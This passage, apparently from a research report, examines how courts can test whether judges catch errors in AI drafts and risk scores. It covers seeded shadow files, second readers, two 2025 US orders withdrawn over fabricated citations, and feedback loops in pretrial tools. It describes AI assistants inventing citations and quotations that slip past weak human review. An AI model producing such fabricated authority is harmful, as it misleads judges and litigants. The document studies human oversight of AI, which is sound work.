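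Shadow files are less realistic than live ones because the judge usually knows that nothing is at stake, which may make her careless, and that someone is marking her work, which may make her unusually careful. Testers can check for this by comparing her time on shadow files with her time on similar live ones. If she spends 20 minutes on a shadow draft and five on a live one, her score probably reflects her best work rather than her usual work.

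In matters that judges decide entirely on paper, a court could mix fictitious files into the ordinary queue. Judges would have agreed to occasional tests but would not know which files were fictitious. Staff would have to keep orders in these files out of the public record. The method can't work where parties appear at a hearing. Classroom training cases are less realistic because the judge has no other cases waiting.

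### Writing down a view first

If a judge records a provisional view before seeing an AI answer known to be wrong, testers can measure automation bias directly as the share of cases in which she had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the wrong one.

Asking for a judge's view before showing the AI's advice may also protect the judgment being measured. In laboratory experiments with mock defendants, wrong algorithmic advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before making their own judgment. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Schlegel warns that a judge who turns to AI before reviewing the record may let it shape the analysis, because the tool tends to build an argument for whatever conclusion the prompt suggests.

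Appeal judges are in a similar position because they start from another court's finished ruling. In *Die Entscheidungsfindung von Richtern*, Warmuth (2025) tested German appeal judges and found confirmation bias on a question of law but not on a question of fact. Confirmation bias here is a tendency to favour the existing conclusion. Warmuth lists a blind first review as a possible reform to civil appeals. The rulings came from human judges, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI drafts, but it suggests that courts should seed legal errors as well as factual ones.

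A judge can defeat the test by writing "undecided" every time, or by reading the draft first and entering its result as her own view. The second is worse for the court because the record will show that she independently agreed with the draft every time. Software can keep the draft locked until she enters a view, but it can't stop her clerk from describing the draft to her. A judge who has written down her view may also stick to it when a correct draft disagrees.

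### Withholding advice in some cases

A court can measure how much the assistant's advice changes decisions by withholding it in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did with the PSA. If the court also knows which advice was wrong, the comparison can test the judges' review. Suppose that, in cases where the advice is wrong, judges decide 85 of 100 correctly without seeing it and 60 of 100 correctly after seeing it. The advice then caused a net 25 more wrong decisions per 100 cases.

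The design of the test can affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's responsiveness to advice as depending partly on the experiment, including which cases receive advice. This fits Noti and Chen's finding that online workers followed advice much more closely when they saw it only in selected cases. A court that withholds half of the advice may therefore measure a stronger influence than the tool will have when judges see its advice every day.

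Judges can also easily get around withholding by using a commercial chatbot, as many of the control judges in Pakistan presumably did.

### A second reader

A court can have other people recheck a random sample of finished cases. The sample must include drafts that the judge approved, because those contain the errors she missed. Suppose she rejected 50 of 1,000 drafts, 40 of them rightly. Second readers then check a random 190 of the 950 she approved and find errors in 4. That implies she missed about 20 faulty drafts in all, so she caught 40 out of 60, a hit rate of 67 percent. With only four errors in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 87 percent.

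Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues carried out a review of this kind in Los Angeles for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), though the documents came from debt buyers rather than an AI system. A default judgment is a ruling for a plaintiff whose opponent never responded, and the court's research attorneys check each request for one. Trained law students reread 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller sum, and 32 percent needed an amended claim before judgment.

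In one random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have ruled out judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the students checked. Because six is a small number, missing all six is still compatible with the court catching as many as 39 percent of such defective requests. Nobody could have learned of these misses from the court's approval records.

Second readers make mistakes too. In the Los Angeles review, pairs of students agreed on 88 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the legal requirement, so the researchers used three readers per case and took the majority view. A second reader should also work without knowing what the judge decided, or the second review may repeat the judge's mistakes. Judges can game the test if they know in advance which cases will be sampled, and a second reader who works in the same court may be reluctant to mark a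 colleague wrong.

### Time and source logs

Software can log how long a judge had a draft open and which of the cited cases she opened. These logs are much better at ruling out a proper review than at confirming one. A judge who approves a 2,000-word draft after 40 seconds did not read it, but if she had it open for 20 minutes, she may have read it closely or been doing something else.

Worledge and colleagues estimated review time in Los Angeles by dividing the attorneys' hours by the number of cases. By their estimate, the attorneys had about four minutes to check a file of roughly 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements, or about four seconds a page. Even a diligent reader would miss things at that speed.

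Less time does not always mean worse review, though, because a citation that takes a judge straight to the right page can make her both faster and more accurate. Once judges know that the court counts clicks, they or their clerks can open every source without reading any. A judge who reads on paper will look negligent in the log, so the court should treat a suspicious log as a reason to test her with shadow files, not as a finding against her.

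### Experiments with faulty advice

No published experiment appears to have given serving judges AI drafts with known errors and counted how many they caught. The closest evidence in law is a randomised trial that Worledge and colleagues ran with 66 law students. It used mistakes an AI assistant made on its own instead of planted ones.

The students had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each debt case. One group worked alone. The other saw recommendations from a language-model assistant, which marked each of seven requirements as satisfied or not and linked its explanation to highlighted passages in the file. The researchers knew the right answers from their three-reader review.

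Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone 93 percent and students with the assistant 94 percent. Students with the assistant also spent about 26 percent less time on each requirement. The reported hit and false-alarm rates make it possible to calculate *d′* for three kinds of defect:

| Effect of the defect | Defects | Caught alone | Caught with assistant | *d′* alone | *d′* with assistant |
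|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Reduces the sum | 18 | 11 | 17 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Requires an amended claim | 44 | 38 | 39 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Sensitivity rose in every row, but for different reasons. The assistant helped students notice excessive sums. For claims that needed amending, students with the assistant caught only one more defect, but their false-alarm rate fell from 31 to 18 percent. A court that measured only hits would have missed most of that gain. The counts of defects are small, and the website marked any unfinished item as satisfied, which may have reduced hits among the unaided students, who were slower.

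Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although some accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. On average, the assistant was wrong on about 7 percent of checks, and students using it on about 6 percent. If the students corrected more than half of its mistakes, they must also have rejected correct advice in more than 2 percent of all checks. Their review was real, but it added some errors while removing others, and the net improvement over the assistant alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

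This is encouraging evidence for tools that cite their sources, but the students worked under easier conditions than a court's. They had more than twice as long per case, a checklist and no backlog. Experienced staff might catch more of the assistant's mistakes, or they might catch fewer because they have learned to trust it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, telling some that a person had set the mark and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective rating if they believed AI had set the original. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to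 get assumed instead of being tested". A court could copy the design by giving judges the same faulty memo, attributed to a clerk for half of them and to the AI assistant for the rest.

### Two orders withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals (2025) had denied a motion to dismiss a securities suit in a June 30 opinion. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate (2025) had issued a temporary restraining order on July 20 in a suit brought by a teachers' union. According to the ABA Journal, the opinion misstated case outcomes and contained fake quotations, while the restraining order referred to allegations, parties and declarations that did not exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also reports misquoted state law.

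Both judges explained what had happened in letters that October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked them. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of his chambers and of the school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said an early draft went onto the docket before the usual levels of review, which include citation checking, and Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

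If the letters are right, we can learn little from the two cases about how many errors a careful review would catch, because the review never took place. The cases do show that a court with a review procedure can still publish an order that skipped it. Neither judge says in his letter whether he read the draft before it went out in his name. The letters are also the judges' own accounts of an embarrassing mistake, and nobody has published an independent investigation.

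In both cases, the other side's lawyers found the errors. Defence counsel wrote to Neals 22 days after his opinion. In Mississippi, the defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order within three days. Parties who lose a ruling have a strong reason to check it, but a debtor who never came to court will not check it. We also can't calculate an error rate from two known failures, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted orders US courts issued that year or how many contained errors that no one reported.

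The same gap affects the much larger count of errors in lawyers' filings. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, according to Scientific American, but it includes only errors that somebody caught. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court caught them. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out. This is a clear but single example of a judge's review failing on AI text.

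Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print each cited case and attach it to the draft. Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review procedure. Printing the cases should stop nearly all invented citations, but it will reveal a misreading only if someone reads the printout. A second clerk helps more if the two clerks miss different errors. If each catches 80 percent of errors independently, only 4 percent get past both. If they share the same blind spots, up to 20 percent do, and either clerk may relax because the other is also checking. Neither judge describes any plan to measure this. Better reading would not have prevented a mix-up of files. The simplest fix for that is a docketing system that blocks an order until the judge has confirmed the final version.

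### Can a duty to review do harm?

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment on algorithmic advice with Yiling Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. They assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but he finds that the evidence suggests they cannot. The rules therefore give false reassurance, which lets governments adopt faulty tools they could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the person assigned to check the tool gets the blame instead of those who bought it.

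The US federal courts' guidance fits his description in some respects. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Congress that its interim guidance recommends that users "review and independently verify" all AI output and reminds them that they are accountable for the work. The guidance also cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. But the office's account mentions no test of whether judges and clerks have time for that much checking. Verifying every statement in a long draft could take up most of the time the tool saved.

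The best reply to Green is that oversight can take different forms. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations that helped them verify an answer could reduce that reliance. They designed their assistant to help users verify its answers, then measured the result. Green could accept much of this, since he proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a tool. He and the designers disagree more about what a government may assume about review before anyone has tested it than about whether review can work.

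Green's argument is strongest for risk scores. A judge can notice that the score sheet lists another man's conviction, and a court can plant that kind of error to test whether she does. But she can't see that the formula gives too much weight to age, so requiring her to review each score won't protect defendants from a badly built formula. A judge who looks can find more of the errors in a draft, so the reply to Green is stronger there.

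Testing can also give false reassurance. A court could run an easy test with a few invented citations, publish a hit rate of 100 percent and use it to defend a poor tool. To guard against this, the court should have someone outside the project choose the errors, and should decide beforehand how low a hit rate would lead it to restrict the tool. A reviewer who misses half of the serious errors provides little human oversight, whatever the law requires.

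### From risk scores to drafted text

Judges who use risk scores do not seem to accept them blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite frequent overrides in several courts, and the declining influence of Virginia's score, as reasons to worry less about automation bias. But frequent overrides do not show that judges review the scores skillfully. Judge B overrides as often as Judge A, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges' overrides made outcomes worse.

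Their review also leaves out AI tools that generate documents, and there are good reasons not to extend its conclusion to them. Rejecting a ten-page draft takes more work than departing from a bail score, because the judge has to write a replacement instead of just announcing a different decision. At a bail hearing, she has usually formed an impression of the defendant from the charges and the lawyers, but she may know nothing about a cited case except what she reads in the draft.

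Judges may also work in a different order with an AI assistant than with a clerk. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk before the clerk writes, so the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. A judge who asks an AI assistant for a draft before reaching a decision loses the protection of that earlier discussion. In Pakistan, about a fifth of judges' use of JudgeGPT involved asking it for the result, the reasons or the opinion itself.

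Other features of drafts help the judge. She can check a draft's citations, though she couldn't check a formula's weights, and in contested cases the losing side will probably read the order closely. Some judges also have strong habits of doing the work themselves. UK Supreme Court justices in the focus groups said that they write their own judgments and go back to the original cases even when an assistant has analysed them. But those justices have few cases and plenty of help, whereas drafting tools are most attractive in busy trial courts, where judges have the least time to check and the parties are least likely to have lawyers.

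Over-reliance is probably a greater danger with drafted text than with risk scores, but no study has compared the two directly. A court could compare them using shadow files, showing some judges a legal error in a one-line recommendation and others the same error in a finished order. If judges caught 80 percent of the errors in recommendations and 60 percent of those in orders, about 80 errors in each form would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each judge reviewed several files.

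## Feedback loops between the system and the court

Trials, override records and seeded errors measure a court as it is during the test. A tool in daily use also changes which defendants are released, what their records contain, which judgments the legal databases hold, and how lawyers and judges work. A feedback loop forms when these changes affect the data or behaviour that the court later uses to evaluate or retrain the tool. The court can then mistake the tool's effects for evidence that the tool was right.

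Risk instruments in courts seldom retrain automatically. The PSA is a fixed table of points, so retraining usually means somebody refits a formula on recent cases every few years. This slows the feedback loops but doesn't change how they work.

### Missing outcomes

Suppose a tool predicts that 50 percent of young defendants with no fixed address will miss court if released, when the true figure is 30 percent. Judges release only people with a predicted risk below 40 percent, so they jail the whole group. When the developers refit the tool two years later, they have 1,000 new cases from the group but no data on whether any of those defendants would have come to court. This is the selective labels problem again, but now it also affects the next version of the tool.

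The next estimate depends on how the developers treat the 1,000 cases. If they drop them, the old estimate of 50 percent stands. If they fill the gaps with the tool's own predictions, they add 500 imaginary missed dates, and the wrong estimate seems to rest on much more data. If they count the jailed people as not having missed court, the predicted risk falls far below 30 percent. Judges would then release the group, and the court would learn the true rate without having planned to.

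The error lasts only when the tool overestimates risk. If it had predicted 30 percent for a group whose true risk was 50 percent, judges would have released these people, and the missed court dates would have shown up within months. A court that keeps refitting its tool will therefore tend to correct underestimates of risk but keep overestimates. An ordinary validation study may not reveal the overestimates, since a group with no releases has no outcomes to check. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that such studies often pay too little attention to how outcomes come to be observed.

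Releasing some people from the group at random would break the loop. If the court released 50 and 15 missed court, the estimated rate would be 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The court could then reject the tool's estimate of 50 percent, but the true rate might still be above the judges' threshold of 40 percent. If it released 100 and 30 missed court, the range would be 21 to 39 percent, and the court could conclude that it had been jailing a group whose rate was below the threshold.

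Differences between judges can provide the same information without a lottery. Suppose one lenient judge is randomly assigned 200 members of the group and releases 180, of whom 50 miss court. The group's rate of missing court is then between 25 percent, if none of the other 20 would have missed it, and 35 percent, if all of them would have. But this works only while some judges disagree with the tool. A score that makes judges more consistent, which a court may count as a success, also removes the variation that would expose the score's mistakes.

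A complete loss of outcome data, as in the example, is unlikely where judges often depart from the tool, as they did in the mid-Atlantic city and in Dane County. Some outcomes are missing in every court that jails people before trial, but the argument for the full loop, in which an error survives repeated refits, rests on arithmetic, not on the history of a particular court's tool.

### Releasing people in order to learn

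In computer science, exploration means making some choices that look worse than the alternative in order to learn from them. For example, a website might show a few visitors an advert they seem likely to ignore. A court would explore by releasing some people it would otherwise jail. It would never need to jail anyone it would otherwise release, because the system can learn how people behave after release only from those who are released.

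Releasing people by lottery still raises serious objections. In the example, 30 of the 100 people released would miss court. If the tool predicted violent crime instead, some of the harm would fall on victims who never agreed to take part. A judge also has to decide each case on its facts, and a lottery result is not a fact about the defendant. The 900 people still in jail could fairly ask why 100 others with the same records were released.

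By its own threshold, the court should have released all 1,000, but it can't find that out while it releases none of them. At a true risk of 30 percent, 700 of them would have come to every hearing.

The argument for exploring is therefore strongest for missed court dates and minor charges, where an error does limited harm and the court can send reminders. It is weak for violent crime, where a court should rely on decisions its more lenient judges have already made. This takes longer but exposes nobody to a new risk. Letting judges veto individual releases would make a lottery easier to accept, but they would probably veto the people who looked most likely to miss court, so the estimated rate of missed court dates would be too low.

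### Predictions that change the outcome

A feedback loop can also form when the tool's prediction affects the person it is about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In a court, a high score can lead to detention or strict supervision, and either may change whether the person offends later.

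Let *θ* stand for the weights in a formula, *Z* for one case (a person's recorded facts and what he later did), and *L*(*Z*; *θ*) for the formula's error on that case. *D*(*θ*) is the mix of cases that arises when the court uses the formula with weights *θ*. A formula *θ*\* is performatively stable if

*θ*\* = argmin over *θ* of E[*L*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*).

No other formula has a smaller average error on the cases that arise while the court is using *θ*\*. Refitting on those cases would produce the same weights.

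*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple model that shows how much a stable formula can hide. The actual rate of an event is *s* + *b* × (predicted rate), where *s* doesn't depend on the prediction and *b* is the strength of the prediction's influence. Suppose that in one county strict supervision causes people to lose their jobs, so a higher prediction leads to more reoffending, and the rate is 21 + 0.3 × prediction. In another county supervision helps, and the rate is 45 − 0.5 × prediction. Both counties start with a prediction of 50 percent and repeatedly refit the formula to the latest rate.

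| Round | Harmful supervision: predicted | Actual | Helpful supervision: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 36 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 31.8 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 35 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| Stable point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both counties end up with a perfectly calibrated prediction of 30 percent. But if the prediction had been zero, so that nobody got strict supervision, 21 percent would have reoffended in the first county and 45 percent in the second. The programme is therefore harmful in the first county and helpful in the second, and a calibration check doesn't show the difference. After round 1, the second county sees 20 percent reoffending where the tool predicted 50, and could wrongly conclude that the tool overestimates risk. If it then cuts back supervision, reoffending rises to 35 percent.

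The stable point in this model is *s*/(1 − *b*), which is 21/0.7 in one county and 45/1.5 in the other. Refitting leads there only if *b* is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that refitting converges if the error measure meets certain conditions and small changes in the formula cause only small enough changes in the cases, and that otherwise it may never settle. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make refitting settle even when *b* is large, but the penalty also shrinks the predictions. With a penalty of 0.5, the first county's formula would settle at 17.5 percent while about 26 percent reoffended, which would mislead a judge who reads the score as the defendant's actual risk.

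A stable formula is not always the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their algebra also applies to defendants. Suppose that, before any score has an effect, half of a county's defendants have a 70 percent risk of reoffending and half have a 30 percent risk. A score above 50 percent then raises the real risk, and a score below 50 percent lowers it, by a fifth of the score's distance from 50 percent. The stable formula predicts 75 percent for the riskier half, and 75 percent of them reoffend. The formula with the smallest average squared error predicts 83 percent for them, and about 77 percent reoffend. It is more accurate because it pushes people's risks closer to 0 or 100 percent, where outcomes are easier to predict. A court that chose between the formulas on accuracy alone would pick the one that leads more high-risk people to reoffend.

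The court's response to a score may also differ between groups. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that Kentucky judges took a "moderate risk" label to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Suppose two groups both have an *s* of 21, but the court treats one more harshly, so that its *b* is 0.5 and the other's is 0.3. Their stable rates are then 42 and 30 percent. A refitted formula would show a 12-point difference that the court had created. The Kentucky evidence covers only how judges read the label, and the rest of the example is hypothetical.

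The value of *b* was probably small for bail in Dane County, because the trial's researchers estimate that bail changes the behaviour of few defendants. Long detention or years of supervision could have a larger effect.

A score can also affect the next score without changing anybody's behaviour. If jail leads people to plead guilty, as the results from Mecklenburg County suggest, it adds to the convictions that the PSA counts. A man jailed because of a high score is therefore more likely to have a higher one the next time he is arrested.

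Hardt proves that two consecutive refits are enough to calculate *b*. In the first county the prediction fell by 14 points and then by 4.2, so *b* is 4.2/14, or 0.3. But the method fails if anything else changes between the refits, and a good deal will change in the years between two refits of a court's formula. A court would do better to vary the supervision or the display of the score at random, as Dane County did with its sheet, and measure the effect directly. Researchers have shown the full loop in theory and in simulation, where Perdomo and colleagues tested refitting on a real data set with invented responses, but they have observed only parts of it in courts.

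### Scores that predate a reform

Koepke and Robinson report in *Danger Ahead* that legislators in all fifty US states had changed their pretrial systems within five years, often adopting risk scores in the same reforms. The scores are based on data from before the changes. They call the results "zombie predictions" because the results describe the risks of a bail system that no longer exists. If a reform helps people come back to court, a score based on the older data will overstate the risk of releasing them.

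Text reminders are the clearest example. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly sent automated reminders to some of 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Courts issued warrants for missed dates against 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them, a drop of about a fifth. Suppose an instrument built before the reminders puts a man's risk of missing court at 40 percent. If reminders cut every risk by a fifth, his real risk is 32 percent, and a judge who relies on the instrument and releases people below 35 percent would wrongly keep him in jail.

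An AUC test wouldn't detect the problem, because the ranking of defendants stays the same. The ranking would change if reminders helped people who forget their court dates but not people who mean to run away.

Other kinds of help can make a score outdated too. Kentucky's instrument treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail, told The Intercept that her homeless clients come back to court with the charity's assistance, and that "the algorithm wouldn't tell you that". Her account includes no return rate, and the charity may choose clients who are likely to come back, but she describes a cause of lower risk that the formula could not include.

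The outdated score creates a feedback loop when judges follow it and jail the people who would have shown that the reform works. Old missed court dates also stay on people's records, and the PSA still counts them even if a text reminder would have prevented them. Dane County began texting reminders while it was testing the PSA, which might be one reason the scores there were so poor at distinguishing people who would miss court from those who wouldn't. The trial can't test that guess because the reminders applied to both halves of the trial.

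Koepke and Robinson argue convincingly that a reform can make a score's estimates of risk wrong, but the estimates won't always be too high, as they fear. A reform that releases more people may release some who are riskier than anyone in the old data, and then the score could be too low. This problem is easier to fix than a complete lack of outcomes, because a county that releases more people soon has new cases to learn from. Until it has enough cases to refit the whole formula, it can compare predicted and actual rates in a few hundred recent releases and rescale the percentages. A randomised trial has measured the effect of reminders on missed court dates, but the claim that reminders have made a particular court's score too high is so far an inference.

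### AI-drafted judgments as precedent

With language-model assistants, the loop runs through the legal database. An assistant drafts an order, the judge signs it, the database adds it, and another judge's assistant later retrieves it as authority.

Suppose the draft misstates what a real case decided, and the judge signs it without noticing. The next assistant can then find the signed order and quote its false statement accurately, and a citation checker will find nothing wrong. Checkers do better with invented cases, which have no entry in a case database. In Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers gave about 100 drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations in two case databases. GPT-5.1, now an old model, invented 6.57 percent of its citations. The researchers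 could tell because the databases held no such cases, but that test would not detect a false summary inside a real order.

It is hard to know how many judgments contain AI text. Only two judges in the federal survey by Jaitley and colleagues reported drafting filed documents with AI, and LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 2.7 percent of judges use it to edit such documents. Those figures don't count clerks who use AI without telling the judge. In Pakistan, the detector that Mehmood and colleagues used flagged some text even in the control judges' opinions.

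AI-text detectors are better at following a trend than at judging a single document. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a detector on more than 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government sources. Scores were close to zero for 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that paraphrasing or an unfamiliar kind of text can fool detectors, and list telling AI drafting apart from AI editing as an unsolved problem. A court could run the same test on its own orders, using its 2021 orders as the baseline.

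AI-written orders would matter more if search systems favoured them. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which search models that compare the meaning of texts ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes this preference to the training data, from which such models learn to treat surface features of machine text as signs of relevance. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no such preference when a language model graded the relevance of passages that another model had rewritten. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because the experiment tested the grader and not the search model.

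If 10 percent of the passages in a legal database are machine-written, and the search system is twice as likely to pick a machine-written passage as a human one, machine-written passages would make up about 18 percent of what the assistant reads. But these experiments used general text, and there appears to be no published test on judgments. JudgeGPT's keyword formula also works differently from the search models they tested. A court could test its own system by having a model rewrite 1,000 passages from old judgments without changing the law in them, then counting how often the rewritten version ranks above the original. A count of about 500 would suggest that the system has no preference.

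Retraining language models on their own output is a related worry, because repeated rounds can make the text degenerate. Hardt's survey of that debate is fairly reassuring, as it reports that keeping real data in the mix or adding fresh data can stabilise the process. The retrieval loop is more pressing for courts because it needs no retraining. One false statement in an order can spread as soon as the order enters the database.

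Nobody has traced an AI error from one judgment through an assistant into another, so the full loop has been argued for but not demonstrated. The closest court example is the US order that relied on a lawyer's invented precedents. In Pakistan the loop may barely operate, because the country doesn't systematically digitise trial-court judgments.

The simplest protection is for databases to mark withdrawn and corrected orders and for assistants to exclude them. Courts could also have assistants cite the original case instead of a later order's summary of it. A New York bill would address the problem before orders are issued by prohibiting judges from using fabricated legal authority in their written decisions, according to Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). But a prohibition doesn't help a judge who hasn't noticed the fabrication, and it might not cover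 orders that misstate real cases.

### Lawyers who write for the tool

Once people know how a tool works, they can change the information it receives. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. A lawyer who knows that an out-of-state address counts against his client might give the court the address of an aunt who lives nearby. If the client moves in with her, he may be easier to reach, and the address is still a sign of reliability. If he doesn't, a local address becomes a weaker sign of reliability for everyone who gives one.

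The court evidence on risk scores is mildly reassuring, since Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of manipulated scores or adjusted charges in Virginia. The Dane County commissioner asked questions about the sheet, so lawyers had a reason to build their arguments around it, but the trial didn't measure whether they did.

Language-model assistants give lawyers more ways to tailor briefs to the software. A brief could repeat the exact terms that a keyword search ranks highly, or state its conclusion in a form that a summary is likely to copy. This tailoring is still a prediction, but researchers have measured the use of AI to write filings. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of US federal courts, found that in a random sample of 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026, the share flagged as containing AI text rose from essentially zero to more than 18 percent. In two California counties, Stanford researchers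 found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits outside debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

These figures matter even if nobody is trying to influence the judge's assistant. If AI makes filings longer and more numerous, judges have more reason to use AI to summarise them, and the filings will differ from the 2023 briefs on which a court may have tested its assistant. A court can measure how much wording alone affects the assistant's proposals by giving it two versions of each brief, one plain and one written to appeal to a search system. If the proposed result changes in 5 of 100 pairs, style is influencing the proposals.

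### Judges who lose practice or change their standards

A judge who stops writing first drafts may become worse at spotting a weak argument. The usual evidence comes from fields such as flying and medicine, where people fear losing skills because a machine now does the work. That evidence is a reason to test judges, but it can't show how much skill they would lose, because their work differs. A pilot practises a physical routine, while a judge who no longer drafts still hears argument and reads briefs.

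People's standards can shift without any loss of skill. In Noti and Chen's study, for example, online workers began to imitate the algorithm. The closest observation from a court comes from the Dane County commissioner, who said he had learned to guess part of what the PSA would show. But Virginia's score lost influence over the years, so growing dependence is not inevitable.

Both changes distort a comparison of decisions with and without the tool. The comparison understates the tool's effect when judges learn from it, as may have happened in Dane County, and overstates its benefit when they lose practice. Suppose judges decide 88 of 100 cases correctly with an assistant and 85 without it. Three years later they still get 88 right with it, but only 78 without it. The measured benefit has grown from 3 cases to 10, although the assisted decisions are no better.

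A court can find out which is happening by having judges decide a few closed cases without the assistant each year. The cases should be equally difficult from year to year, and the first round should take place before the assistant is introduced. The court should score newly appointed judges separately. A judge who has never drafted a ruling without AI has no score from before she used it, so the court would have to compare her with colleagues who learned the work before the assistant was introduced.

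## Monitoring a system after adoption

A court has to keep testing a tool after adopting it, because defendants, laws, judges and software all change. For risk scores, the usual method is revalidation, which means repeatedly checking on recent local cases that the score still predicts what the court uses it to predict. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, a US professional body, advises courts to do this every two to three years.

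### The steps of a revalidation

*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) tested the PSA in the New Mexico county that includes Albuquerque, where judges have had the scores in felony cases since June 2017.

The researchers started with 59,642 cases that opened between July 2017 and June 2023, and kept 22,387 in which staff had completed a PSA, the court had released the defendant and the case had closed. They left out 9,901 cases in which the defendant spent no time in the community. Leaving out these cases raises the selective labels problem again. It usually lowers the AUC, because if judges jail the riskiest people, those they release are more alike and harder to rank.

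They then linked each case to court and jail records. Of the people released, 25.1 percent missed court, 19.2 percent were charged with a new crime, and 4.8 percent were charged with a new violent crime.

To calculate an AUC, researchers compare every person who had the event with every person who didn't. They count 1 if the person with the event has the higher score, a half if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise, and take the average. For a yes-or-no flag, this reduces to

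AUC = (1 + share flagged among people with the event − share flagged among people without it) / 2.

The rates Severson and Ferguson report imply that the PSA flagged 30.7 percent of the people who later faced a violent charge and 16.2 percent of everyone else. The AUC is therefore (1 + 0.307 − 0.162) / 2, or about 0.57. The flag missed more than two-thirds of the people it was meant to identify, and 91 percent of those it flagged had no new violent charge.

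Checking calibration is less direct, because the PSA gives scores from 1 to 6 instead of percentages. Researchers can calculate the actual rate at each score and compare it with the rate in the previous study. A judge who has learned that a score of 4 means a one-in-four chance of missing court needs to know if that chance has risen to one in three.

Finally, the researchers repeat these calculations for each race, sex and type of offence, and report the results to the court. The report should also state how many cases they excluded and why.

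### One instrument in four studies

The University of New Mexico has studied the state's PSA three times. Its first validation, in 2021, covered Bernalillo County cases up to March 2020, and the 2024 revalidation extended that to June 2023. In the third study, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tried to test the instrument across the rest of the state but had good enough data from only two judicial districts. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, provide a comparison from Multnomah County, Oregon, which adopted the PSA in June 2023.

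| | Bernalillo, 2021 | Bernalillo, 2024 | Two other districts, 2025 | Multnomah, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,289 | 22,387 | 10,872 | 7,077 |
| AUC for missed court | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| AUC for new crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| AUC for violence flag | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Missed court at scores 1 and 6 | – | 11% and 45% | 10% and 52% | 15% and 43% |
| New crime at scores 1 and 6 | – | 8% and 30% | 8% and 40% | 8% and 32% |
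| Violent crime without and with flag | – | 4.0% and 8.7% | 4.7% and 12.7% | 5.8% and 10.1% |

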